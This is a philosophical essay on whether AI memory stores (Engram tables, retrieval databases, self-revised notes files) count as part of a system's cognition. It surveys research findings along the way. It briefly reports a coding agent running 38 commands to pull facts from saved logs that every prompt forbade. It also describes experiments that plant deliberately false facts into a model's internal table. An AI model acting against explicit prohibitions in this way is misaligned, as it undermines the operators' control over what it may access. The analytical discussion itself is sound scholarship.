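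How deep in the system retrieval happens affects the endorsement condition more than the others. When a search result is in the context window, the model can compare it with other text, attribute it to its source or follow an instruction to ignore it. With a built-in table or a nearest-neighbor store, a mixing weight sets how much the entry counts. The entry's influence reaches the network already blended with everything else, so the network can't scrutinize the entry separately when it is retrieved.

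That satisfies the wording of Clark's criterion but perhaps not its purpose. Otto's trust is an attitude he could lose, whereas λ is a setting that would stay at 0.25 even if every entry in the store were false. Engram's gate is closer to an attitude because it responds to context, but it measures whether a row fits the surrounding text, and a false fact can fit well. Telling a model to use its own knowledge worked with GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's study, but it would not help here because the model cannot distinguish a fact in a built-in table from its own knowledge.

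Once the model has written "51st Street", those words are in its context window, and it can still check them against a map or retract them. Similarly, Inga can't inspect a memory before it comes to mind and can only doubt it afterwards. A system that uses a mixing weight is therefore roughly in Inga's position, while an agent that reads its notes is in Otto's.

### Reading and remembering

This suggests that prompt retrieval is a kind of reading and internal retrieval a kind of remembering. Someone who holds that view might add that only remembering draws on the thinker's own beliefs. Clark and Chalmers considered the same objection to their Otto example, since Otto gets his information by perception while Inga gets hers more directly. They replied that describing the case this way comes close to begging the question. On their view, Otto's brain and his notebook form one system, so information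 passing between them stays inside that system. Calling this perception already assumes that the notebook is outside.

Clark and Chalmers allow one real difference, that looking something up involves a visual experience and remembering usually doesn't. To show that this difference is shallow, they describe the Terminator, the robot from the Arnold Schwarzenegger film. When it recalls something, the information appears as a display in its field of vision. It seems odd to deny that these are its memories just because of how they are presented.

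A language model that retrieves through its prompt is in much the same situation as the Terminator. Everything reaches it as tokens, including the user's words, its own earlier replies and the contents of its notes. If arriving as text made something foreign to the model, its own replies would be foreign too. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because models can misidentify the source of text, whereas the Terminator presumably doesn't confuse its display with the view behind it.

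The distinction between reading and remembering is also less sharp inside the network. When a model answers, it draws on stored states, the keys and values it saved while reading the prompt. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats these states as memory that the system discards after use, unlike the lasting memory in the weights, but some systems keep them. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report describes saving some of them to disk so that a later request with the same opening text can reuse them. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps most of a long prompt's detailed states in the computer's ordinary memory and brings back a selected part. An agent's notes file could therefore be processed afresh on Tuesday or reloaded as states saved on Monday, depending on which is more efficient. It would be strange if that choice determined whether the agent believed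 the address.

In his later essay *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers ties extension to perception and action. Roughly, an outside object extends a mind when the thinker uses it by perceiving it and acting on it, as Otto does when he opens his notebook and reads. This is compatible with the 1998 reply that perceptual access doesn't disqualify the notebook as a place for beliefs, but it adds that there may be no extension without such access. On this reading, the neural implant from the Tetris example is part of its owner's inner equipment.

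Under this restriction, model-initiated search is the best candidate for extension, because an agent that calls a search tool and reads the results does something like acting and perceiving. With always-on retrieval, the model reads the retrieved text but does not act to get it. Using Engram's table or the store in an extended mind transformer involves neither acting nor reading, so both look like ordinary inner memory. Oddly, the extended mind transformer would then not be an example of an extended mind.

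A built-in store may still be part of the system's cognition. Defenders of embedded cognition can accept this while denying that a notebook is part of its owner's cognition, because they never denied that inner memory counts. Evidence that a built-in table works like memory therefore only weakly supports the claim that a file of notes does.

### Deeply connected stores of text the system never accepted

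A store wired into a network isn't necessarily the network's own, because it can hold text that the system never accepted. Khandelwal and colleagues could build their store from any text. Borgeaud and colleagues enlarged RETRO's database after training, from 600 billion tokens to 1.75 trillion, so the model could draw on passages that had played no part in shaping it. If a hospital loaded its drug handbook into such a database, the handbook would reach the network's middle layers, but neither the model nor its harness would have accepted any of it. Conversely, an agent may have written and accepted every line of a notes file that it can reach only through the prompt.

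Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, separate depth from origin more completely. They run an already trained model on each of the most common short phrases and save its internal states as a table. They then train a new model around that table, adjusting the connections and gates but never the entries. In their larger experiment the new model averaged 53.9% across nine benchmarks, against 52.4% for one with an ordinary Engram table. The entries are vectors, so the new model never reads them as text, and they sit as deep in the network as its own weights. But the new model did nothing to put them there, so they fail even the weaker version of the origin condition.

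The new model learned to use its table during training, but the model in the *EngramEdit* experiments had no training with its new entries. Cai and colleagues changed rows in a finished model and left everything else fixed, and many of the facts they wrote were deliberately false. After 2,000 such edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited questions and 97.0% of the reworded ones. It could also combine edited facts in chains of reasoning, with nearly three times the accuracy of the best rival editing method. When Cai and colleagues disabled the changed rows for a fact, the model mostly went back to its old answer.

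Clark and Chalmers raised a similar puzzle, whether Otto believes what is in his notebook after someone has tampered with it, and declined to give a general answer. The edited model uses the planted fact constantly, reaches it easily and gets no cue to doubt it, so it believes the fact by Clark's three criteria, but not by the 1998 list, because it never accepted the fact. It would be useful to test the edited model under the pressure that Slocum and colleagues applied, since an edited row resembles in some ways both the trained-in facts that their models mostly kept asserting and the prompted facts that those models stopped asserting.

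Deep stores also make an entry's origin harder to check and its content harder to correct. Software can label a line in a notes file with its source and date, and a user can read the line and delete it, just as Otto can correct the museum's address without altering his dentist's. An Engram row in DeepSeek's model is 256 numbers, and unrelated phrases can share it. When Cai and colleagues' edits caused new errors on unrelated questions, more than 92% of those errors involved a row the edits had changed.

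## Agents that summarize and rewrite their own memory

An agent can rewrite a line of its notes in seconds, whereas changing one fact in an Engram table takes special tools and can cause errors elsewhere. Some philosophers think extended cognition consists in this kind of handling. On their view, a store doesn't have to work like inner memory or sit close to the network, as long as the thinker handles it in the right way.

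### Turning the page as part of remembering

Mark Rowlands (2009), in an essay also titled *The Extended Mind*, finds two claims in the Otto example. The first is that the sentence in Otto's notebook is one of his beliefs when he uses it in the right way. The second is that his handling of the notebook, such as finding the page and holding it where he can read it, is part of his remembering. Rowlands defends only the second. On his account the sentence is never a mental state, but opening the notebook makes information available to Otto that was only present before.

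A notes file can satisfy this account more easily than Clark and Chalmers's. Under this account, an agent whose file contains the museum's address wouldn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street on Monday night, when nothing is running, but its search of the file on Tuesday could be part of its remembering the address.

The account also reinterprets the differences between inner and outer memory. Rupert argued in 2004 that outside stores differ too much from human memory to be the same kind of thing. For example, people remember pairs of items better when they make up their own connection between them, which is called the generation effect. Rupert argued that a notebook would show no such effect if an experimenter wrote the connecting sentences in it. Rowlands replies with Richard Menary's idea of cognitive integration, which holds that inner and outer processes work well together because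 they are unlike each other. A written page stays the same until someone changes it, and its owner can rearrange what is on it. If outside structures did only what the brain already does, people would have little reason to use them.

That reply leaves open why the handling is part of thinking and not just a help to it. Rowlands answers with four conditions that together are enough to make a process cognitive:

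1. It processes information.
2. Its proper function is to make available information that would otherwise be unavailable.
3. It does so by producing a representation in the thinker.
4. It belongs to that thinker.

An agent's search of its notes plausibly meets the first three of Rowlands's conditions, if a language model has representations. Rowlands calls ownership the most difficult condition to explain, and it is also the hardest to apply when a separate program maintains the notes.

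Kirsh and Maglio's research on Tetris suggests why people handle outside structures in this way. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994), they separate pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal, from epistemic actions, which change the world to simplify the problem. Pressing the button to see whether a shape fits is an epistemic action. Maglio and Kirsh later reported in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve, even though they also get faster. If those moves were mistakes, practice should have made them rarer. An agent that sorts its notes by topic does something similar, since sorting doesn't itself answer a question but makes later questions easier to answer.

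### One-way, two-way and reciprocal flow

Some ways of using a store involve more of this handling than others. Heersmink, in *Mind and Artifact*, distinguishes three levels by how information moves between a person and an object. It moves one way when someone reads a map or a dictionary, whose content the reader can't influence. It moves two ways when someone writes a shopping list and reads it later. It is reciprocal when each step depends on the one before, as when a writer drafts an outline, fills in some details and then changes the outline because of them. Heersmink thinks reciprocal flow ties person and object so closely that it is better to treat them as one cognitive system.

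| Store | Flow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only corpus, such as a hospital's drug handbook | One-way | The agent can search the text but can't change it |
| Write-once log of events | Two-way | The agent reads what it wrote, but old entries don't shape new ones |
| Notes file that the agent keeps revising | Reciprocal | Each version depends on the version before it |

Otto's notebook reaches only the middle level. Heersmink points out that Otto writes down the museum's address because he may go there, not because of anything already in the notebook. By this measure, an agent that keeps revising its notes is more closely integrated with them than Otto is with his notebook.

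A log can also be reciprocal without anyone editing it. If an agent reads ten old entries, draws a conclusion from them and adds it to the log, the new entry depends on the old ones. Heersmink allows that the levels overlap. The useful test is whether what the agent reads affects what it writes next.

### From recording to replacing

The Smallville agents, introduced in *Generative Agents* (2023), went through the early stages of a reciprocal cycle. Software records their perceptions in the memory stream. One of the paper's sample entries, for an agent that works in a café, is "The refrigerator is empty".

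The software chooses which entries the agent reads before acting by combining scores for relevance, importance and recency. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, and it gave cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. The recency score falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the software last retrieved the entry, so after a week unread it is about 43% of its starting value (0.995^168). Each retrieval restores the recency score to its starting value, so an entry the agent reads today is easier to retrieve tomorrow.

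The agent then reflects on what it has recorded, and the software adds the agent's conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. Human judges rated agents with reflection as more believable than agents without it (29.89 against 26.88). But the agents sometimes embellished what they remembered. The software did not condense or replace old entries, so the stream kept growing.

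Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, describe SOMEM, a system that archives each new conversation word for word and then has the agent revise a set of linked text documents, sorted by topic. The agent can add a sentence, regroup paragraphs or split a document that has become too broad. It dates each statement and links it to the archived messages that support it. In one example, a meeting moves to a new venue, and the agent revises the existing paragraph to cite both the original plan and the notice of the move.

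Before an edit takes effect, ordinary code checks it for broken links and changes to the archive, but the code can't check whether a revised sentence is true. If an edit fails, the old notes stay in place. Otherwise the code rebuilds a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent entries. To answer a question, the agent starts with a short file of standing preferences and the recent entries, then searches and reads as it chooses, going back to the archive when the notes lack a detail.

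A system can also revise its estimate of how useful each note is. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Bayesian updating, which adjusts an estimate as evidence comes in. A small separate model estimates the chance that a note will help with the current task, and how certain that estimate is. This distinguishes a note that worked in its only try from one that worked in 97 of 100. The textbook version of the calculation, which treats all success rates as equally likely at the start, gives the first note an estimate of 2/3 and the second 98/102, or about 96%. After each task, the system retries it with one note left out at a time and credits the notes whose absence turns success into failure.

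Despite the paper's title, the belief is about the note's usefulness, not its content. If an agent's note listed the museum on 51st Street, this method could lead the agent to use the note less often, but it would not correct the address to 53rd.

### What rewriting adds to a plain log

Fu and colleagues measured the value of rewriting on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations. SOMEM answered 88.96% correctly with GPT-6 Luna. It scored 86.04% when they hid the rewritten documents and let the model search only the archive, and 80.32% when they hid the archive and left the documents. Access to the rewritten documents therefore added about three percentage points, and access to the archive's plain log added about nine. The researchers removed access only at question time, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have organized its notes without an archive.

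Those three points were expensive. Building the notes and answering the questions cost $229.73 at list prices, including $118.85 for the notes. Mem0, which stores short extracted facts, scored 80.32% on the same questions for $6.75. The notes are reusable, though, so a system can spread the cost of building them over many questions.

Fu and colleagues also had four models read notes that three of them had written. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash each scored lowest of the four when reading their own notes, though by small margins, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came second on its own. The models therefore showed no sign of a generation effect. An agent's notes seem to be as useful to other models as to the agent itself. This is convenient for engineers, but it makes it harder to argue that the notes belong to their writer in any special way.

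Rewriting helps more when the system makes small changes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an agent's lessons as separate items, each with counters for how often it helped or misled. The model proposes a few new items after each task, and ordinary code merges them into the list. On agent tasks this method beat strong competing methods by an average of 10.6%. The researchers designed it after watching another method in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60 those notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

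### Details that summaries drop

Most agents lose information less abruptly than that. When a long conversation fills the context window, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, using ten software-development conversations and 1,146 questions about them. They cut each conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work, and repeated the process twice.

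With the full conversation, a small open model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. That fell to 43.2% after one round and 36.8% after three, compared with 11.8% when the model had no information. After three rounds, it answered 62.0% of questions on users' general preferences, 36.3% on lessons from earlier mistakes, and 31.5% on facts about the project. Some of the loss may be due to the added text, which gave the model more to search through. When Dennis and colleagues instead trained the facts into the model's weights, it answered 80.4% correctly.

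The other measurements also show that most of the harm comes from discarding the original text. In a test from *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a very small model read a long document containing twelve facts and compressed its memory as it went. When each summary overwrote the last, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it kept the original passages and searched them, it recalled about 95%, no matter how often it compressed its memory.

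*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that began with ten planted facts in its context. After 106 of its 108 summaries, the context contained none of them. The two exceptions followed a search that happened to bring the facts back into view, and the next summary lost them again. Near the end, the agent ran 38 commands to retrieve the facts from log files the harness had saved, although every prompt forbade this. These searches fit Rowlands's description of remembering quite well, since the agent made information available to itself by acting on files outside the network. They also show that the harness can store a fact for days while the agent has no regular way to reach it.

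Missing facts are at least easy to notice in some cases. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which Claude had a summary of 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed to about a 37th of their original length. Of 20 sampled questions, it answered 8 correctly, said it no longer had the information for the other 12, and gave no wrong answers. The sample is small, but admitting that information is missing is better than guessing, and the agent could then look for the original.

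### Notes that get worse with each revision

Rewriting can also leave an agent with notes that are wrong or misleading. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it revise a file of general lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes through the set, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

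To find out which part of the process caused the damage, the researchers ran a similar experiment with different limits on what the model could do to its notes.

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with earlier notes in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
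| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The second and fourth rows are hard to reconcile with the view that reciprocal flow is a sign of a better memory. Hiding the earlier notes, which turns a reciprocal arrangement into a two-way one, raised accuracy by 20 points. Much of the harm came from each step depending on the last, which Heersmink counts as closer integration.

Stronger agents with full control over their notes did better for a while. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%. Of the four models, only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without notes. When the researchers let models either keep raw records or condense them, the models mostly kept them.

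Individual mistakes can also persist. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a summary after every action, using the previous summary and the latest observation. If the summary wrongly records a step as finished, the next version may repeat the mistake. The researchers traced the claims in one run and found that some false ones remained after new observations contradicted them, and others returned after the agent had corrected them. A single run does not show how often this happens.

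In theory, rewriting should limit such errors. *RoMeRL* (2026) proves that if each update has at least a probability λ of correcting a wrong entry, the entry stays wrong for at most 1/λ further updates on average. With a one-in-five chance of correction, that is at most five updates. But errors can last much longer when λ is small, and in the run that Choi and colleagues traced, the agent kept the false claim even though it had the evidence to correct it.

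### A store that fills with its own errors

A mistake can spread in another way if nothing ever removes entries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this problem in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their store began with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave a financial figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, software picked eight records at random, a model answered a question from them, and the software added the answer to the store. Nobody told the model the true figure or warned it about errors.

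Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a store that was mostly false, often almost entirely so, and 39 ended with one that was mostly true. Only eight fell in between, so an average would describe hardly any of the runs. A store that starts with the same records can lose its errors or fill up with them, depending partly on which records the software happens to pick early on.

A short formula explains the direction at each step. Let *f* be the false share of the store, *n* the number of records, and γ the chance that the model's next answer is false. Then, approximately,

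change in *f* = (γ − *f*) / *n*

If half of 20 records are false and the model answers falsely 70% of the time, the false share grows on average by (0.7 − 0.5) / 20, or 0.01. Models become more likely to repeat the false figure as they see more records that contain it, so a store that drifts in one direction tends to continue in that direction. Chen and colleagues measured γ, the rate of false answers, for each model and then replaced the model with a rule that answered falsely at that rate. The simulated stores became corrupted about as often as the real ones.

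The formula also suggests why the timing of corrections matters, since one new record changes a store of ten much more than a store of 150. Chen and colleagues inserted a fixed number of verified answers early, evenly or late. Without verified answers, 47% of stores ended up with mostly false records. That share fell to 40% with late answers, 33% with evenly spaced ones and 20% with early ones. Admitting only answers consistent with what the store already held made things worse. Nearly every record ended up false, because errors were in the majority and the check rejected true answers.

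Stores went bad most often when half of their first records were false, not when 90% were, so starting with fewer false records doesn't make a store safe. The model's own knowledge gives some protection. In tests on real capital cities, a model shown only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time when it knew little about the subject and 41% when it knew the subject well. Searching by similarity instead of at random cut the share of stores that went bad by 50 percentage points when the stores began 10% false, but raised it by about 7 points when they began 90% false. The study is better evidence that self-written stores can go badly wrong without an attacker than of how often this happens.

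### Human memory also rewrites itself

People's memories change in similar ways. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported in *Remembering* (1932) that people who retold a story repeatedly dropped its odd details and reshaped the rest to fit their expectations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compare their agents' overgeneralized notes with this process. If such errors disqualified a store, they would also disqualify Inga's memory, and the parity principle rules out judging the agent more harshly because its errors are in a file. In this respect an agent that rewrites its notes resembles Inga more than Otto, whose notebook entries stay as he wrote them.

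The comparison with the brain has limits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues draw on the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain records particular events in a fast system and extracts general patterns in a slower one. An agent that overwrites its only record after every task has no such separation, so it can't check a lesson against the event it came from. SOMEM is closer to the brain in this respect, and its archive has the advantage of not fading.

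Errors don't count against integration on the manipulation account either. Rowlands's second condition concerns what a process is for, and a process can have the function of making information available but perform it badly, as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood. An error that passes from one revision to the next is even evidence of integration, because it can spread only if each step depends on the last. But errors do weaken the claim that the notes hold the agent's beliefs. A fact dropped from a summary is no longer available, and a sentence that has changed over twenty revisions may express something the agent never had reason to accept.

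### When a separate program does the rewriting

The manipulation account covers what a thinker does to the world around it. In SOMEM, the agent that answers questions can also revise the notes, so its edits qualify about as well as Otto's edits to his notebook would. OpenAI's Codex differs because it summarizes past work in the background. If the system under test is a single conversation, this rewriting fails Rowlands's ownership condition, although reading the notes could still be the next conversation's own act.

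If the system is the model plus its harness, the background process that rewrites the memory belongs to it, but then the rewriting hardly looks like an action on the outside world. The manipulation account therefore adds little, though the parity principle may still give a reason to count the rewriting as cognitive.

Several programs may also share the work. *Agentic Context Engineering* assigns solving tasks, drawing lessons and updating the notes to three roles. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used one model for all three, but this doesn't show that the roles form a single agent, because the same weights can run many separate agents at once. The system in *Memory as Belief* uses a separate model to rate the notes. Heersmink describes a fourth kind of information flow, among several people and several objects, as with pilots in a cockpit, and treats it as collective cognition, which is related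 to extended cognition but distinct from it.

The working agent's influence on a summary is a better guide to whether the rewriting is the agent's own work. If a summary is written in the background and the agent never sees it until a later conversation loads it, the agent has done little more than supply the material. A developer could change that by having the agent review each summary while the conversation is still in its context window, and reject or correct what is wrong. The review would make the rewriting partly the agent's own work and catch some errors before the next revision builds on them.

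## Objections: does close connection make a store part of cognition?

Suppose an agent consults its notes before every action, finds the right entry each time, acts on it at once, and reviewed every entry before saving it. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, those notes qualify as part of the agent's cognition at least as well as Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa would reject both claims. In their view, the conditions measure how closely a thinker is connected to a thing, and a connection, however close, doesn't make the thing part of the thinker.

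### Connection and parthood

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) give the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip expands as the room warms and so controls the heating. The strip and the heating system constantly affect each other, but only the strip expands. Similarly, a kidney depends on the heart to pump blood through it, but only the kidney filters the blood. In a later essay, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they jokingly ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and give what they take to be Clark's answer: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to assume that a causal connection between two things (coupling) makes one part of the other (constitution).

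They accept the parity principle and think human cognition could have extended beyond the skull, much as some spiders digest prey outside their bodies by injecting enzymes and sucking up the result. But they think that, as a matter of fact, it doesn't.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the joke with a parallel one, in which a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. He says the absurdity comes from expecting a single part to think, which is just as absurd when everyone agrees that the part is inside the mind. He and Chalmers claimed that the right kind of coupling makes the notebook part of a system that thinks, not that the notebook itself thinks. He also asks what could settle which thinker a part belongs to, other than coupling at some point in the part's history.

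Which system a store belongs to is a practical question for AI, because a developer can attach one database to a thousand agents or move it from one to another in a minute, and nothing in the database itself determines whose memory it is. In Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa, coupling determines only which system a part belongs to. Something else has to explain why the part's role in that system is cognitive, so coupling has a smaller role in his argument than they accuse him of giving it.

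For Clark and Chalmers, that explanation comes from functionalism, which defines a belief by its role, whatever it is made of. Khan and Lipizzi give the same explanation for AI. They grant that no measurement of speed or reliability could show that a store is part of a cognitive process, but they claim that a store which an agent reads and writes within a single reasoning step plays the same role as the context window, which engineers already call working memory. They make this claim only for the store that code checked before every security investigation, not for the one from which models recalled a traveler's constraints.

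This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that filling the right role is not enough to make something part of cognition, and functionalists disagree about how finely to describe a role. Notes and brains can both fill the role of supplying a fact when it is needed, but a notebook can't fill a role that includes the details of how people learn and forget. Rowlands points out that each side's argument assumes its own version of functionalism, and he sees a danger of stalemate.

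### Changing the part and changing the whole

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they decide which tissue belongs to a mechanism. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, that relies on experiments instead of a theory of mind. Roughly, a part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at finding its way around a maze, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity in its hippocampus. David Kaplan later suggested using this test to find the limits of cognition.

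A vector database easily passes the first half on questions that the weights can't answer. If a developer changes "53rd" to "51st" in the stored paragraph, the answer will usually change. On questions that the weights can answer, the edit may change nothing, which is the redundancy problem again.

Whether a store passes the second half of the test depends on what counts as the whole. If the whole in Digital Andy's case is the model together with its app, the database passes, because a new question makes the software return different paragraphs, even though the stored text stays the same. If the whole is the model alone, the database fails, because the search is over before the network starts. This is the agency problem in another form. When the model initiates the search, what the network has worked out so far affects what it looks up, so a database can pass even if the whole is the model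 alone. A notes file has a stronger case, because the agent's activity changes the stored text as well as the searching.

Critics doubt that anyone can properly run the second half of the test, which changes the whole's behavior to see whether the part changes. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argue that a whole's behavior is made up of what its parts do, so an experimenter can't change that behavior without directly changing what some of the parts do, and therefore can't isolate an effect of the whole on the part. For a database, the supposed influence of whole on part looks like an ordinary chain of causes, in which a question produces an embedding and the embedding sets off a search. Two people playing chess by mail also change each other's behavior at every move, but neither is part of the other. Both can be called parts of the game, but only by someone who has already decided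 to treat the game as the whole.

The test can still rule stores out. A store is not closely connected to a system if editing the store never changes what the system does, or if nothing the system does ever affects the store. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the store is part of the system's cognition, and it depends on the earlier choice of which system to test.

### Borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa think the dispute can't be settled without a mark of the cognitive, a criterion for what makes any process cognitive wherever it occurs. One of the two necessary conditions they offer is that the process must involve non-derived content, which is roughly content that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, but the meaning of Inga's memory of the address doesn't depend on any such convention. Philosophers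 have several theories of what it does depend on. Fred Dretske, for example, holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Adams and Aizawa think that on any of these theories, Otto's notebook holds only derived content, so his notes are not beliefs.

Clark replies that people think with borrowed content too. Someone solving a logic problem may picture two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands by convention for the members that two sets share. Picturing the circles is plainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention gives meaning to circles on paper, whereas a mental image of them could get its meaning naturally, as a mental image of a tree does. People couldn't have pictured cars before someone invented them, but they argue that this doesn't make the content of a thought about a car conventional.

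That seems a fair answer, but Clark has a better example. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed text that they can later call up and read. The words in these pictures get their meaning from convention, just as the words in Otto's notebook do, and surely we would count the store as part of the Martians' minds even when they aren't reading from it. If so, refusing to count the notebook looks like prejudice about location. Clark complained in his later reply that Adams and Aizawa had concentrated on the circles and not addressed the Martians.

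Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much underived content a process needs to count as cognitive. Adams and Aizawa conceded in 2001 that not every state in a cognitive process must have it, which Clark took as giving up the argument. They said they had been thinking of small items, such as punctuation marks in a language of thought, and that a process with no underived content at all is not cognitive. Menary complains that they give no argument that all cognitive content must be underived, though Adams and Aizawa deny holding so strong a view. Clark's final position is that when Otto reads his notebook, the process includes whatever underived content is in his brain, and that between readings the entry only has to be ready to take part in such a process. He compares this with moral agents, who must be able to reason about the good of others, although no one expects each part of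 them to do so.

### When the model's own meaning may be borrowed

Both sides agree that Otto's brain, at least, has content of its own, but they have no such agreement about a language model. In 2001, Adams and Aizawa considered a related case, a computer that runs the same program as the human mind and multiplies 347 by 957 through exactly the steps a person would take. They say that even this machine lacks cognition unless its states meet the conditions for underived content, though they don't say that no machine could meet them.

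A language model's content may all be borrowed, because the model learned everything from sentences whose meaning people supplied. If so, Adams and Aizawa's condition excludes the weights as well as the notes file, and the system has no cognition for a store to extend. This is an objection to calling the model a thinker, and it gives no reason to treat the model and its database differently.

The other possibility is that some of the model's content is its own. Training shaped the model's pattern of numbers for the museum because the pattern helped it predict text, and no community decided what the pattern would stand for. On Dretske's theory, this training history might give the pattern a function and so a meaning, although it is unclear whether the function would be to indicate museums or only what people write about them.

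In that case the contrast between weights and notes returns, but now it falls within the stores themselves. A vector database like Digital Andy's holds paragraphs, which mean what they do by convention, and beside each paragraph an embedding that a network computed from it. As with weights, nobody assigned the numbers in an embedding a meaning. The extended mind transformers that Klett and Ahle built store only a network's internal states. By the standard of borrowed content, such a store would be a candidate for part of a mind while a text file containing the same document would not, even if the system answered the same questions from both. Clark meant his Martians example to make that sort of verdict look arbitrary, and it looks even more arbitrary here, since an engineer might choose between the two formats to save money.

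Adams and Aizawa argued that brain states don't get their meaning by convention, because we can't pick out a particular state in someone's brain and decide what it will mean. Engineers can pick out states in a network, and Cai and colleagues wrote thousands of chosen facts into the rows of a lookup table. But they had to adjust the numbers until the model gave the answers they wanted, so the meaning of the rows depended on their effect, not on what the researchers decided. This supports the view that the network's content isn't conventional, but it falls well short of showing that the content is the network's own.

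### The same explanation at a lower price

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) raises an objection that requires no theory of content. He asks what extended cognition adds to embedded cognition, the claim that people rely heavily on their surroundings. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy isn't part of the invasion. Rupert thinks we should prefer embedded cognition if it explains everything that extended cognition explains and departs less from what we already accept.

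Extended cognition could still be justified if it gave psychologists a better way of grouping things, with notebooks and brains as two examples of memory. Rupert argues that the two behave too differently for this. In experiments on learning word pairs, for example, people learn a list of married couples in which John is married to Sally. The experimenter then announces that everyone has divorced and remarried, and gives them a new list in which John is married to Mary. People learn the second list more slowly because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem. Rupert says one could perhaps design a notebook that produced the same interference, but that this would only raise the question of why interference is unavoidable inside the head but optional outside it.

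He also considers a looser kind, generic memory, which would include any way of having access to information, but he thinks this is too broad to explain anything. Inner memory systems differ from one another, but many share regularities, such as the mathematical shape of learning and forgetting curves, and he sees little reason to expect notebooks to share them.

Under the parity principle, a store should be compared with what is inside the system in question, so human memory is the wrong standard for AI systems. A language model's weights might not show the human pattern either. The fair version of Rupert's test puts the same fact into the weights of one copy of a model and the context window of another, then checks whether the two copies behave alike. The second copy stands in for a model that has just retrieved the fact, because text from a store reaches most models through the context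 window.

### The same fact in the weights and in the context window

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set of materials described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and four names to choose from. With the whole set of descriptions in its context window, the model scored nearly 100%. When the researchers trained the facts into the weights instead, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing. It chose names it had seen at the end of sentences during training, whatever the question.

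The gap was smaller when the researchers used a hierarchy of 110 real categories and replaced the words with nonsense, so that "gruds" were a type of "abmes" as dogs are a type of mammal. Training alone did produce some correct reversals in this test, perhaps because the related facts supported one another. Putting the facts in the context window still gave better results overall, but it gave almost no advantage on the hardest questions, which were about categories with only one known fact.

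Facts in the weights are also hard to combine. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six small open models on biomedical and academic facts that the models didn't know. After training, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the single facts, but they correctly answered 5% to 18% of the questions that required two facts in sequence. For example, a model might recall that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene, but fail to answer which drug targets a gene active in embryos. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a series of earlier studies in which models also fail two-step questions although they can answer each step.

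An agent might learn in training that the museum is on 53rd Street and that a certain bus runs along 53rd Street, and be able to recite both facts, yet fail to say which bus to take to the museum. It would probably succeed if it retrieved both facts from its notes into the context window. Beliefs are supposed to combine with one another to guide action, which is how Clark and Chalmers explain Otto's walk to the museum. By that measure, the retrieved facts resemble beliefs more than the memorized ones do.

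The weights do better on other measures. When Slocum and colleagues put pressure on models, facts trained into the weights mostly survived and facts in the prompt often did not. So the two kinds of storage behave differently, as Rupert's argument requires, but not all the differences suggest that the weights are the real memory and the context is an aid.

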